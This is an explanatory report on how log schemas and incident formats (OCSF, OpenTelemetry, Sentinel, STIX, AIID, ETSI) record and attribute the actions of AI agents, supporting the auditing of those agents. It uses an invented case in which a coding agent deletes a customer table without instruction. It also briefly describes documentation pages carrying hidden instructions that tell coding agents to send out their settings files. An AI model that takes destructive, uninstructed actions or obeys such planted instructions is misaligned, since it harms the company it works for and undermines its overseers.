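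Agent-BOM also depends on good matching. The OpenClaw version gets many of its connections from code that the researchers added inside the platform. Li and colleagues acknowledge that less detailed logs would produce an incomplete graph. In the invented case, the graph would stop at the message to the supplier's agent unless the supplier provided its own records. If an earlier step had merged two employees' sessions, tracing backwards could lead to the wrong employee's request.

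Finding the reason for an action is difficult even when all the relevant records are in one place and need no matching. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which policy an action followed or where the agent got a booking number. Each question came with the full history of the session up to that action. The paper's best system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best general-purpose AI model tested.

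## What shared event schemas settle: OCSF, OpenTelemetry and others

A shared schema makes records easier to join because every tool puts the same fact in the same field. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers security events in general. Three newer schemas cover AI agents: OWASP's Agent Observability Standard, the agent schema in Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, and the generative AI conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. They can save a lot of work translating between formats, and they give tools a field for an agent's ID, but they don't specify whether that ID stands for a product, a deployment or a single run.

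### How OCSF describes an event

OCSF starts with a dictionary of attributes, which are named fields that each hold a fixed type of data, such as an IP address or a time. Attributes that describe one thing form an object, such as a user, a device or a file. An event class is the set of attributes and objects for one kind of event.

In OCSF, for example, a logon is activity 1 in the Authentication class, which has the number 3002. Every product multiplies the class number by 100 and adds the activity number (Agbabian, 2024), so a logon always has the type 300201, and a SIEM can find logons from all its sources with one search.

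A profile adds the same group of attributes to several classes. For instance, the Host profile can add the device and the user to network events from someone's computer. Vendors and companies can also write extensions with their own attributes or classes.

Each class labels its attributes as required, recommended or optional. If a product lacks a required value, it has to enter a default, usually "Unknown". This helps software match records, because it can tell a missing value from a conflicting one. Recommended attributes have no default and may be absent, although a class can require at least one from a particular set. Facts that fit no attribute can go in the "unmapped" field, and the "raw_data" field can hold the whole original record.

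OCSF also stores the time from the original record separately from the time corrected for clock error. If the clock on a company's gateway ran three seconds slow, an engineer could correct the times as records arrived without losing the originals.

### Who started OCSF and how it spread

AWS, Splunk and other companies launched OCSF in 2022, using parts of a schema from the security company Symantec. Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1.0 Schema Release* reported that the number of contributing organisations grew more than eightfold in the first year. In November 2024 the project joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. By March 2026 it had more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*.

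Security products also use OCSF. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* reports that Palo Alto Networks can send its logs to Amazon's security data store in OCSF, and that CrowdStrike supplies and accepts OCSF data. With this many backers, OCSF is less vulnerable to losing a sponsor than Common Event Expression, which ended when its one government sponsor withdrew.

Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added support for recording AI activity. The latest version appears to be 1.9.0, which was mentioned in an August 2026 proposal to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology.

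AWS wrote in March that ITU member states had supported OCSF the previous December and that the ITU would ratify it as an international standard by June, but the ITU did not do so. Its work on the subject began when it registered the work item *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019), with support from the United States, China Mobile and Symantec. The ITU's work programme still listed the item as low priority in February 2026.

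Under the approval process for this item, a study group first "determines" a text, accepting it as ready for consultation, and approves it later. The OCSF draft is not among the 12 texts that ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) lists as determined in December, and ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) does not list it as determined or approved at the June meeting. In August, the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision of the draft in *X.icd-schemas* (2026) to align it with OCSF 1.9.0 and fix its list of event classes. Russia submitted a paper on "critical issues" in the draft, and ITU (2026) also lists a revised version of that paper from September. The study group's next full meeting is due in January 2027.

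Companies can use OCSF without the ITU's approval. The delay matters more to governments that base their own rules on ITU standards.

### How much work a shared schema saves

Suppose a company has 20 log sources and three systems that analyse them. If each system needs its own translation of each source, engineers must write and maintain 60 translations. With a shared schema they need 20, one for each source, plus up to three more if the analysis systems don't read the schema directly. Products that already produce OCSF records reduce the number further.

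OCSF also makes searching easier. An IP address can appear in many OCSF fields, depending on whether it belongs to a device, a proxy or a server. OCSF therefore has a list called "observables", where a product can repeat such values. An analyst can then search that list for 10.20.4.17 without knowing which field it came from.

There is little measured evidence of the benefit of shared schemas. AWS states that connecting a new source once took weeks of custom development and can now take hours with OCSF and AWS's own services. It does not report how many sources it timed or how complicated they were, and it sells those services. AWS also claims that OCSF's consistent definitions prevent AI systems from misinterpreting the data. That is too strong, because a product can fill in a well-defined field with the wrong value, and some of the definitions that matter for agents are loose. A company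 could test both claims by timing its engineers on a few new sources and checking a sample of the translated records against the originals.

Records can also lose information when another product imports them. Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake* describes an import tool that follows OCSF version 1.1.0, which came out long before the AI additions. The tool also translates some objects, such as the user, more fully than others. A company might therefore record an agent's conversation ID correctly in OCSF and find that the search system has no proper field for it.

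### Where an AI agent appears in an OCSF record

The OCSF object called "agent" describes a sensor. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, which republishes a development copy of version 1.9.0 in another modelling language, defines an agent as software on a device that monitors, collects data or takes action for a central system. Its examples include backup and attack-detection software, and the permitted types include configuration management and remote access. An analyst who searched for the agents on laptop LT-0417 would find the laptop's security software but probably not the coding agent.

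AI activity enters OCSF through the ai_operation profile, which came with version 1.8.0. The profile adds just two objects, according to lmodel. One describes the AI model. The other, message_context, can hold:

- the application that made the request
- the service that handled it
- the AI's role, such as executing a tool
- the number of tokens
- an ID for the session or conversation

None of these fields is reserved for an AI agent's identity. The service can be an agent, but lmodel also gives the OpenAI and Claude APIs as examples of services. An analyst who counted every service as an agent would therefore count model vendors as well as the supplier's agent.

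The agent's ID fits most naturally in the actor object, which describes who or what started an activity. The object has fields for a user, a process, a session and an application, and a record with only one of them is valid. A company would do best to put the agent's ID in the application field, app_uid, because that leaves the user field free for m.osei. But OCSF does not require this. The field also holds the IDs of ordinary programs, so it does not by itself show that the application is an AI agent.

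The profile is also limited to three event classes: API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity. In the invented case, a record of the deletion could use it. The leak alert would normally be a Data Security Finding, where the profile and its conversation ID are not available. The gateway could reasonably record the message to the supplier as either API Activity or HTTP Activity, but only an API Activity record could use the profile.

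### Schemas made for AI agents

#### OWASP's Agent Observability Standard

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* shows how to record agents' actions as OCSF API Activity events, so that existing SIEMs can accept them. Its examples put the agent in the user field and set the user type to "AI Agent". They put most of the detail under "unmapped", including the agent's version, the model, the tool's inputs and the agent's reason for the call.

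This compromise is understandable because the examples are labelled OCSF 1.0.0, a version that had no AI profile. But a detection rule that reads only standard OCSF fields will miss everything under "unmapped". The examples also omit the person who gave the agent its task, because the agent is listed in the field where that person's name would normally go.

OWASP gives three examples in the standard, and each has the session ID in a different place. In a basic tool call, it is under "unmapped", in a section called "context". In a fuller version of the same call, it is in the standard session field of the actor object. In a delegation from a planning agent to an executing agent, it is under "unmapped" again, but in a section called "agent_context". If three developers each copied a different example, their company would have to search three fields to follow one session.

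The activity numbers could cause a more serious error. OCSF's API Activity class uses them to distinguish creating (1) from reading, updating and deleting, but OWASP's examples use 1 for every action, including a database query that only reads. If a developer copied these examples when logging the coding agent's DROP TABLE command, a SIEM rule that looked for the "delete" number would miss it.

#### Microsoft Sentinel's agent schema

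Microsoft's table for agent events suits delegation because it has separate columns for a source agent and a target agent. When the coding agent passes work to the supplier's agent, the coding agent is the source and the supplier's agent is the target. A third set of columns describes a "platform target agent", but Microsoft does not explain how that differs from a target agent. The table also has columns for the user, the application, the model, the tool and the session.

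Microsoft's schema, now at version 0.1.0, requires only the times, the number of events, the product, its vendor, and the schema's own name and version. It recommends including the source agent's ID and makes the target agent, user, tool and session optional. A record could therefore be a valid agent event without identifying any agent.

Microsoft has also chosen not to define a fixed list of event types, because agents can do so many things and the field is changing. One product could call the same deletion "tool_call" and another "execute_tool", and a search for either term would miss the other product's record.

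The optional filter for agent IDs searches the columns for source, target and platform target agents at once. If an analyst filtered for the supplier's agent, the results would mix actions it took with requests it received, and the analyst would have to check the columns to tell which agent did what. The table also uses "agent" in its older sense, in a column called SourceSystem that gives the type of agent that collected the log.

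#### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the attributes gen_ai.agent.id for the agent and gen_ai.conversation.id for the session or thread. Software has to supply the agent's ID only "if applicable" and the conversation's ID only when available.

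The conventions for AI are not stable. In an April 2026 copy of that page, OpenTelemetry labels three general attributes "Stable", one for errors and two for server addresses, but labels every gen_ai attribute "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the project has since moved the AI conventions to a separate repository. The main registry, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, now has a notice of the move in place of the stability labels. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* describes the schema in the new repository as unreleased.

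OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep sending the old attributes by default, and to send the new ones only if the user opts in. An older program may therefore record the model's provider in gen_ai.system while a newer one uses gen_ai.provider.name. Both follow the project's instructions, but a search for only the new name would miss the older program's records.

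### The deletion in four schemas

The record of the deletion from the invented case contains an agent ID, a conversation ID, a tool name and a SQL command, but no user. An engineer could write it in the four schemas like this:

| Fact | OCSF | OWASP | Sentinel | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | API Activity: Delete | API Activity: "Tool Execution" | EventType: any text, such as "tool_call" | gen_ai.operation.name: execute_tool |
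| Agent (agent-77c0) | actor.app_uid, by the company's own choice | actor.user.uid, with the type "AI Agent" | SrcAgentId | gen_ai.agent.id |
| Conversation (conv-58) | message_context.uid | actor.session.uid, or a field under "unmapped" | EventSessionId | gen_ai.conversation.id |
| Tool (run_sql) | api.operation | api.operation, or a field under "unmapped" | ToolName | gen_ai.tool.name |
| Command (DROP TABLE customers_old) | raw_data, within the original record | Tool inputs under "unmapped" | EventOriginalRequestDetails | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments |
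| Person (not supplied) | actor.user | No place in the examples | ActorUsername | No gen_ai attribute |

OpenTelemetry may record the agent and conversation IDs in the span for the agent's run and the tool call in another span. An analyst would then need both spans to find out which agent deleted the table.

Translating between these formats is mostly routine. Once an engineer knows that OWASP's actor.user.uid and Sentinel's SrcAgentId both hold agent-77c0, a short rule can copy one to the other. The user field needs more care, because a SIEM that treats every value in OCSF's actor.user as a person will list agent-77c0 as an employee in its reports when it reads OWASP's version of the record.

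All four versions leave out m.osei because the tool that made the original record never received the name, and no translation can add it.

### Agreeing on a field without agreeing on the agent

Some records differ only in where they put the same information. OCSF's definition of message_context allows a conversation ID in either the "name" field or the "uid" field, so two products could put conv-58 in different places. PeasantsAI's *OCSF mapping*, from a small software project, puts the agent's name in a tag, while OWASP puts it in the user field. PeasantsAI also records a message between agents as Network Activity, whereas OWASP's example of delegation is API Activity. These differences are a nuisance, but a company can write a rule for each one once somebody notices it.

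Records that use the same field for different things are much harder to repair. OpenTelemetry defines gen_ai.agent.id as the unique identifier of the agent, and Microsoft defines SrcAgentId in almost the same words. Neither definition specifies when two runs count as the same agent. OpenTelemetry's sample value looks like the ID of an assistant stored with OpenAI, and one such assistant can hold many conversations. Microsoft has a separate column for the blueprint, so SrcAgentId is probably meant for a deployment such as an Entra agent identity. Another vendor could reasonably issue a new ID for each run.

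Suppose six employees each have their own deployment of the same coding agent, and together they run 300 sessions in a week. The number of different agent IDs in the records depends on what each tool means by an agent:

| What the ID stands for | Different IDs in the week | Effect of joining records on the ID |
|---|---|---|
| The product | 1 | Combines all six employees' work |
| A deployment | 6 | Combines each employee's sessions |
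| A single run | 300 | Keeps each session separate |

An ID for a product, a deployment or a run would be valid in either schema. If one tool records deployments and another records runs, the company can connect them with a table that lists each run's deployment. If a tool records only the product, that ID doesn't identify the deployment or run, so the company has to match records by device, account and time.

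Conversation IDs have a similar weakness. OpenTelemetry uses one attribute for a conversation, session or thread, and OCSF accepts any ID that groups messages in the same context. An employee might give the agent ten separate tasks in one chat thread over a week. The deletion would then share its conversation ID with nine tasks unrelated to the database.

Even the database may appear under two names. OpenTelemetry recommends that its data source attribute match the ID used by the AI system, not the database's own name. Developers can add database attributes as well, but if they don't, the agent's record might refer to "source-4" and the database's log to "crm-prod". An analyst would then need the agent's configuration to find out that these are the same database.

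Google's *AgentAttributionInfo* has separate fields for an agent's type, ID, name and owner, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether the actor was an agent. But the owner may not be the person who gave the agent the task. Google Cloud's *Ai*, a format for Google's security platform, is less precise because it uses the same ID field for a model that generated text and an agent that performed an action.

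### Two valid records that do not join

A company could adopt OCSF everywhere and still fail to connect two records of the same deletion. Suppose the coding agent's SQL tool signs in to the database with a shared account called svc_sql. The monitor that intercepts tool calls and the database itself both log the deletion, and the company translates both records into OCSF 1.8.0. Leaving out routine fields such as severity, the monitor's record contains:

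- Class: API Activity
- Time: 14:06:40
- Actor's application ID: agent-77c0
- Application in message_context: coding-agent
- ID in message_context: conv-58
- Operation: run_sql

The database's record contains:

- Class: Datastore Activity
- Time: 14:06:41
- Actor's user: svc_sql
- Activity: Delete
- Table: customers_old

Both records meet OCSF's rules for the actor, because one has an application and the other has a user. The monitor's record also meets the rule that message_context must contain an application or a service. But the two records share no identifying value. An analyst who searched for agent-77c0 would find the request but no proof that the table was deleted, and a search for deletions in the database would lead only to svc_sql.

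The analyst could try to match the records by time, or by table name if the monitor kept the original SQL command in raw_data. Neither method would work if two agents had sent the same command at about the same time, perhaps because the first attempt seemed to have stalled. The database would record one successful deletion by svc_sql, and the analyst could not tell which agent's command had caused it.

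OCSF's ai_operation profile is already available for Datastore Activity, so the database's record could include the missing link, conv-58, in message_context. But the database can log that value only if the SQL tool sends it with the command, and OCSF does not control what the tool sends.

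## What STIX shows about sharing threat records between organisations

In the invented case, the company cannot search its supplier's logs. Organisations commonly share their findings about attacks in a format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). It can describe attackers, their methods, the signs of an attack and reports of where those signs were seen. Organisations have used STIX for more than a decade, so there is evidence of which parts they fill in and which they leave blank.

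A log schema such as OCSF records what happened on a system, for example that svc_sql deleted a table at 14:06:41. A STIX record more often states a conclusion that other organisations can act on, such as that a certain web address delivers malware. STIX also has objects for plain facts about files, addresses and processes. But according to *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), the corrected standard from the standards body OASIS, these objects do not capture "the who, when, or why", so other objects have to supply that information.

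STIX data may also leave out how an attack unfolded. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) analysed the STIX version of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. It measured which techniques appear in a campaign, but not the order of the steps, what caused what or which attempts failed. An investigator would still need the logs to tell whether an approval came before a deletion.

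### Objects and relationships

STIX data forms a graph, in which objects are the points and relationships are the lines between them. Suppose Company A finds a documentation page with hidden instructions that tell coding agents to send out their settings files. It publishes an indicator, which contains a pattern for detecting the page, and links it to a description of the attack. Company B then finds that three of its agents have fetched the page:

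| Object | ID (shortened) | Content | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | indicator--1 | Pattern that matches the page's web address | Company A |
| Attack Pattern | attack-pattern--2 | "Hidden instructions in documentation" | Company A |
| Relationship | relationship--3 | indicator--1 "indicates" attack-pattern--2 | Company A |
| Sighting | sighting--4 | indicator--1, seen 3 times at Company B | Company B |

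Company B can use the indicator without seeing any of Company A's logs, and Company A learns that the page has reached someone else.

A sighting must identify what someone saw, but the observer, the place and the underlying data are optional. Its count is also separate from the number of underlying observations. In OASIS's example, one sighting of an infected machine may rest on millions of observations of its network traffic.

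### Identifiers, versions and duplicates

A full STIX ID consists of the object's type and a long number. OASIS recommends a random number for most objects, including indicators and incidents, so if Company C found the same documentation page independently, its indicator would have a different ID from Company A's.

For plain facts such as a web address, OASIS recommends calculating the ID from the content, so two companies that describe the same address should produce the same ID. This works well for public addresses, but many companies use the same private address ranges, so two unrelated laptops with the address 10.20.4.17 would get the same ID. STIX also has no object for an agent's session, so companies have no agreed set of values from which to calculate a session's ID.

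In STIX, only an object's creator may issue a new version of it. The new version keeps the object's ID and has a later modification time. If Company B finds a mistake in Company A's indicator, it can publish an Opinion object recording its disagreement, or a corrected indicator under a new ID. OASIS recommends linking the correction to the original with a "derived-from" relationship but does not require it.

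The creator also decides whether a change needs a new version or a new object. In an OASIS example, two creators make the same correction to a name. One updates the object, while the other permanently revokes it and issues a replacement. A count of IDs would give one in the first case and two in the second.

When two organisations separately describe the same thing, anyone can link the two STIX objects with a "duplicate-of" relationship. OASIS does not specify which object is the duplicate or what the receiver should do about it, so one receiver might merge two reports of the same leak while another counts both.

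### Why OASIS replaced version 1

MITRE introduced STIX in 2012 with the US Department of Homeland Security, which later contributed the specification to OASIS. OASIS published *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1* (2017) and approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two main problems with STIX version 1. It used XML and allowed objects inside other objects, which made the data hard for software to read. It also allowed several structures for the same threat. One provider put a suspicious address inside the indicator, while another created a separate object for the address and referred to it by ID. Version 2 uses JSON, a lighter text format, and mostly keeps objects separate, linking them with relationships.

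The move from version 1 to version 2 of STIX was slow and created new duplicates. Almost 70% of the objects Jin and colleagues found, in data running to April 2023, were still in version 1. Some providers had also converted old records to version 2, so the same file hash appeared in both versions. Companies usually exchange STIX through a protocol called TAXII, in which a provider puts objects in a collection and subscribers' software fetches them. A TAXII server cannot offer both versions, so Jin and colleagues had to collect them from separate servers.

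### What organisations share in practice

Jin and colleagues collected 10.4 million objects from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. After they removed duplicates, about 6.4 million remained. Almost 95% of the version 2 objects were indicators. There were about 49 indicators for every relationship and 1,840 for every sighting, so subscribers received long lists of suspicious files and web addresses with little information about how they were connected or who had encountered them. (Some providers also grouped objects in reports, which the relationship count leaves out.)

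The share of version 2 indicators with a given field varied widely:

| Field | Status in version 2.1 | Indicators that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection pattern | Required | 100% |
| Name | Optional | Almost 100% |
| Description | Optional | 92.7% |
| Type of indicator | Optional | 17.1% |
| Creator | Optional | 10.2% |
| Date when it stops being valid | Optional | 1.4% |

Nearly every indicator had a name, even though that field is optional. The researchers found that sources used different objects and fields even for the same threat, and they think the likely cause is that each source's web form has different options and defaults. If so, a field for an agent's session or for the person who authorised it would probably stay empty unless software filled it in automatically.

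A subscriber may need the missing creator names to judge whether two reports are independent. Two indicators for the same web address might come from two companies that found it separately, or from one company whose report reached the subscriber by two routes.

#### Errors in the data

Many fields contained the wrong kind of information. In both versions, 19% of Threat Actor objects had the name of a piece of malware or an attack method instead of the attacker's name. Information about attack methods was often only in free text, which software cannot easily use. This was the case for 98% of version 2 indicators, although the keyword search behind that figure was right for only 87 of 100 sampled descriptions.

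Links between objects were also unreliable. Jin and colleagues compared version 2 indicators with reports by security companies. The named attacker matched the reports for 46% of 27,352 indicators, and the named malware matched for only 5% of 1,661. Some of the mismatches may be different names for the same malware, since producers often invent their own names. Even so, a receiver should not treat a link in a public feed as proof of who or what was responsible.

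The basic indicators were better. Of the 672,985 looked up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many security products, at least one scanner flagged 78%. The rate was 99.8% for web addresses with a named producer and 77.7% for those without one. This is weak evidence that naming the producer improves quality, because a single producer, PhishTank, supplied all the addresses with a named producer.

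These results come from public sources, and paid feeds may be better. Geras and Schreck (2024), who interviewed 25 specialists about how they maintain quality, also warn that threat intelligence is less reliable without rigorous checks.

#### How often feeds overlap

About 38% of the objects repeated something from the same source, but only 4% repeated something from a different source. One source, JamesBrine, had a repeat rate of 69%. A subscriber who counted every object as a new threat would therefore overcount even with a single feed.

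Paid feeds also overlap little. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) reports that Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors and found an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0%. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) describes the comparison as covering indicators for 22 attacker groups. The vendors may have observed different attacks, or different files and addresses from the same attacks. A low overlap between two lists of agent incidents would be ambiguous in the same way.

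Jin and colleagues could find duplicates by comparing values such as file hashes, because a file has the same hash everywhere. Two companies' accounts of an agent deleting a table would probably contain no such value, so duplicate incidents would be harder to find than duplicate indicators. The STIX figures give no reason to expect fewer of them.

### The Incident object

STIX has an Incident object, but OASIS calls it a "stub". Apart from the properties common to most STIX objects, such as an ID and creation time, it has only a name and an optional description. It has no fields for when the incident began, what harm it caused, how severe it was or whether it is over. OASIS also defines no relationships specific to incidents, so organisations have no standard way to record that an alert belongs to an incident or that a particular account caused it. The April 2025 corrections did not change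 this.

Version 1 had a much fuller Incident object, with 34 attributes. Jin and colleagues found 29,086 incidents in that format, but those records used only four of the attributes. Providing more fields evidently did not lead to detailed reports, although this finding may mostly reflect the practices of AlienVault, a large provider that regularly shared incidents. The version 2 data contained no Incident objects.

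The company and the supplier in the invented case could make their reports easier to join by using "external references", an optional STIX property for IDs from other systems. If both added the A2A task ID, task-9b2, a receiver could tell that the incidents involved the same task. They would have to agree to do this, because the Incident object doesn't require it.

### How MITRE ATLAS uses STIX

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* page lists a STIX version of the data, which other products can import. For example, ThreatQ, a threat intelligence platform, imports each ATLAS technique as an Attack Pattern object with its description and references.

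A shared catalogue avoids some duplicates. Company A could link its indicator to MITRE's existing object for a technique instead of writing its own attack pattern. STIX requires anyone who republishes an object unchanged to keep its ID, so other companies that linked to the same technique would use the same ID.

But a technique describes a method, and two unrelated attacks can use the same method. ATLAS also assumes an attacker. The copy of ATLAS from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, opens with a technique in which adversaries search published research to learn how a victim uses machine learning. ATLAS can help classify the malicious documentation page, but it is a poor fit for an agent that deletes a table through bad judgement.

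### Harm without an attacker

STIX can represent such an agent, but only awkwardly. The Threat Actor object is for people, groups or organisations with apparent malicious intent, yet OASIS's list of motivations for threat actors includes "accidental", with the example of a well-meaning employee who causes harm through distraction or poor training. A company could stretch this to cover an agent, but other organisations might then treat the agent as hostile. The Tool object fits no better, because it describes legitimate software that attackers can use.

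The least misleading way to record the agent is probably as an Identity object of the class "system", linked to an Incident. But "system" covers any computer system, and OASIS's example is a SIEM. The standard relationship between the two objects, "related-to", would not show whether the agent caused the incident or detected it. A company can invent its own STIX relationship, such as "caused-by", but another company might choose a different name.

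STIX allows organisations to add properties to existing objects or create new object types, and OASIS suggests extending the Incident object in particular. The company could use an extension to describe the agent properly, adding its ID, the session, the person who requested the work and any approval.

MITRE used custom objects for EMB3D, its catalogue of threats to embedded devices. MITRE's *Accessing EMB3D Data* explains that device properties did not fit a standard STIX type, so MITRE created its own. It put threats in the existing Vulnerability object, so someone counting vulnerabilities in a collection that combines EMB3D with other data could count EMB3D's threats as well. EMB3D shows that an organisation can publish an extended format, but not that other companies' products can use the additions.

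Extensions can also conflict. If two companies each add a property called "agent_id" directly to the Incident object, one may use it for a deployment and the other for a single run. OASIS warns about this and recommends unique names, but the standard has no rule for resolving clashes. OASIS prefers that companies put new properties in a separate section labelled with the extension's own ID, which keeps the two properties apart but does not translate between them.

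Software that does not recognise an extension may reject the record or ignore the added part. Jin and colleagues did not measure how often either happens. If the supplier's software ignored the company's extension, it would show the incident "Customer table deleted" without the agent, the session or m.osei's request.

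## Proposals for a shared classification of AI incidents

The Incident object in STIX holds little more than a name and a description, so organisations that exchange incident reports need another way to record what harm occurred and why. Researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed several classifications for AI incidents. They overlap on basic facts such as the title and date, but differ on what counts as one incident. None of the field lists described below has a dedicated field for an agent's session.

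### What each proposal treats as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reports that the engineer Sean McGregor began in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, often a news story, and human editors decide which incident it belongs to. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). There are far fewer incidents than reports, with more than 3,000 reports describing about 750 incidents in 2024.

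*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why the database's working definition of an incident is hard to apply. The definition covers an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against many families over an uncertain period. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family. The database classes repeated harms with the same causes and the same AI system as "variants", such as when a translation program makes the same offensive mistake for many users.

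The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm was only plausible, the OECD calls the event a hazard. If the company in the invented case restored its deleted table from a backup before anyone needed it, AIID's editors could record a near harm, and therefore an incident, while the OECD would classify it as a hazard.

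Some proposals cover only attacks. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define an AI security incident as one that affects, or could affect, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. They also want reports to record the attacker's malicious intent, to confirm that the event is a security incident. Although their definition requires harm, they interpret "potentially affected" as including weaknesses found in testing, and they suggest that a stricter version may be better.

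At a NIST workshop in May 2026, two of the agency's staff proposed covering both attacks and other failures, in separate categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes "AI cybersecurity incidents", in which someone compromises an AI system, from "AI-induced incidents", in which misuse or malfunction causes harm without such a compromise. The coding agent's deletion of the table would belong in the first category if hidden instructions in a document caused it, and in the second if the agent misjudged the task. The database's log would look the same either way, so nobody could choose a category from that log alone.

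*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has since added a definition written for agents. ("Super intelligence" is again the federal term for AI.) It describes a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a deletion that m.osei had requested would not qualify. The definition does not mention harm, so an uninstructed deletion could qualify even if the company reversed it within a minute. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

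*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an open question whether a classification can cover every incident, have no overlapping categories, and still be detailed enough to be useful.

### The fields they ask for

AIID's basic record has seven fields: an ID, title, description, date, alleged deployer, alleged developer and alleged harmed parties. Outside groups add further classifications, which the database calls taxonomies. AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use:

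- The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, covers the harm and the sector where it occurred.
- The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers what the system was for, the technology it used and how it failed.
- The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the type of risk, whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

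A researcher could in principle combine the first two to find out which technical failures cause which harms. But in 2024, only 214 incidents had a CSET classification and 188 had one for goals, methods and failures, so at most a quarter of the database could have had both.

CSET has separately proposed a standard set of components for incident reports, covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. It recommends that governments make these the basis of mandatory reports. It also calls for an independent agency to investigate incidents, because some facts may not be apparent when a company first reports one.

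The security taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues is more technical. Its 26 questions cover topics such as the model's version, where its data and code came from, the root cause, who had access and which safeguards were in place. The researchers consulted 12 industry experts and then tried a draft on incidents from existing databases. Their form includes an incident ID and a field for links to related incidents, which would help a receiver recognise two reports of the same event. But the form does not handle systems with several AI models, so the researchers suggest repeating the questions about the system for each model. This would be laborious when reporting an incident that involves a lead agent with four sub-agents on different models.

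*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields for recording AI incidents in sectors such as telecommunications and energy. Four contain details about the submitter and sources of a report, which the database would not publish. Agarwal and Nene compared the other 26 with the fields in AIID and in AIAAIC, another public collection. Only five were in both: the ID, title, date, deployer and developer. Neither database had a field for the severity of an incident, its cause or the version of the application.

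The two databases also differ in which incidents they include. Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC includes smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. They do not consider this an AI incident because AI did not malfunction or make a decision. Merging the databases would therefore require reviewing the incidents as well as translating the fields.

### ETSI's common container

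In March 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published the most detailed attempt at a common format, AI Common Incident Expression. It has two published parts. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) specifies a directory for finding incident databases and related resources. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) specifies the incident report itself, called the "common container".

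The container closely follows a reporting framework that the OECD published in February 2025. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. ETSI keeps those seven and adds the version of the format, so its container has 30 fields, of which eight are required:

1. The version of the format
2. A title
3. A description of the incident
4. How the AI system relates to it, such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" or "human error"
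5. Who is submitting the report
6. The location of supporting material, preferably a lasting web address
7. Severity
8. The type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic

The optional fields include the date, country, product, affected parties, the AI system's level of autonomy and whether several AI systems were involved. A valid report could therefore omit both when the incident happened and which product was responsible. The date field holds only a day, so if an agent deleted three tables in one afternoon, a receiver could not tell from the date which deletion a report described.

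#### Identifiers

Part 1 defines an identifier as a string of letters and numbers that uniquely identifies an AI incident, but neither part has a field for one. A directory entry may include a related identifier before its name, but these entries mainly describe databases, specifications and other directories. In the invented case, the company and its supplier could each submit a valid report about the leaked records, but the reports would share no ID. The container also has no dedicated field for an agent or session ID.

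#### Links to security formats

ETSI modelled its directory on Global CVE, a decentralised system for publishing software vulnerabilities. Organisations can run their own directories and copy entries from one another. The directory can also list "enrichment" material, including bills of materials for AI systems, so a graph like Agent-BOM's could probably accompany an incident report.

The container itself has weaker links to security tools, with no field reserved for a CVE number, a STIX object or an OCSF event. A company could put the address of such a record under supporting material, but the receiver's software would have no set way to identify the type of record. ETSI lists a third part, a "security container", which may deal with this. ETSI says its preparatory work found a basic split between the information people need for AI safety and for AI security.

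#### Errors in the specification

ETSI's published text needs correcting before companies can use it reliably. The OECD's severity scale runs from hazard to disaster. ETSI's version lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster", although Part 1 defines the term. The text lets a reporter enter a value that isn't listed, but the machine-readable schema in the annex doesn't, so software that followed the schema strictly would reject "disaster".

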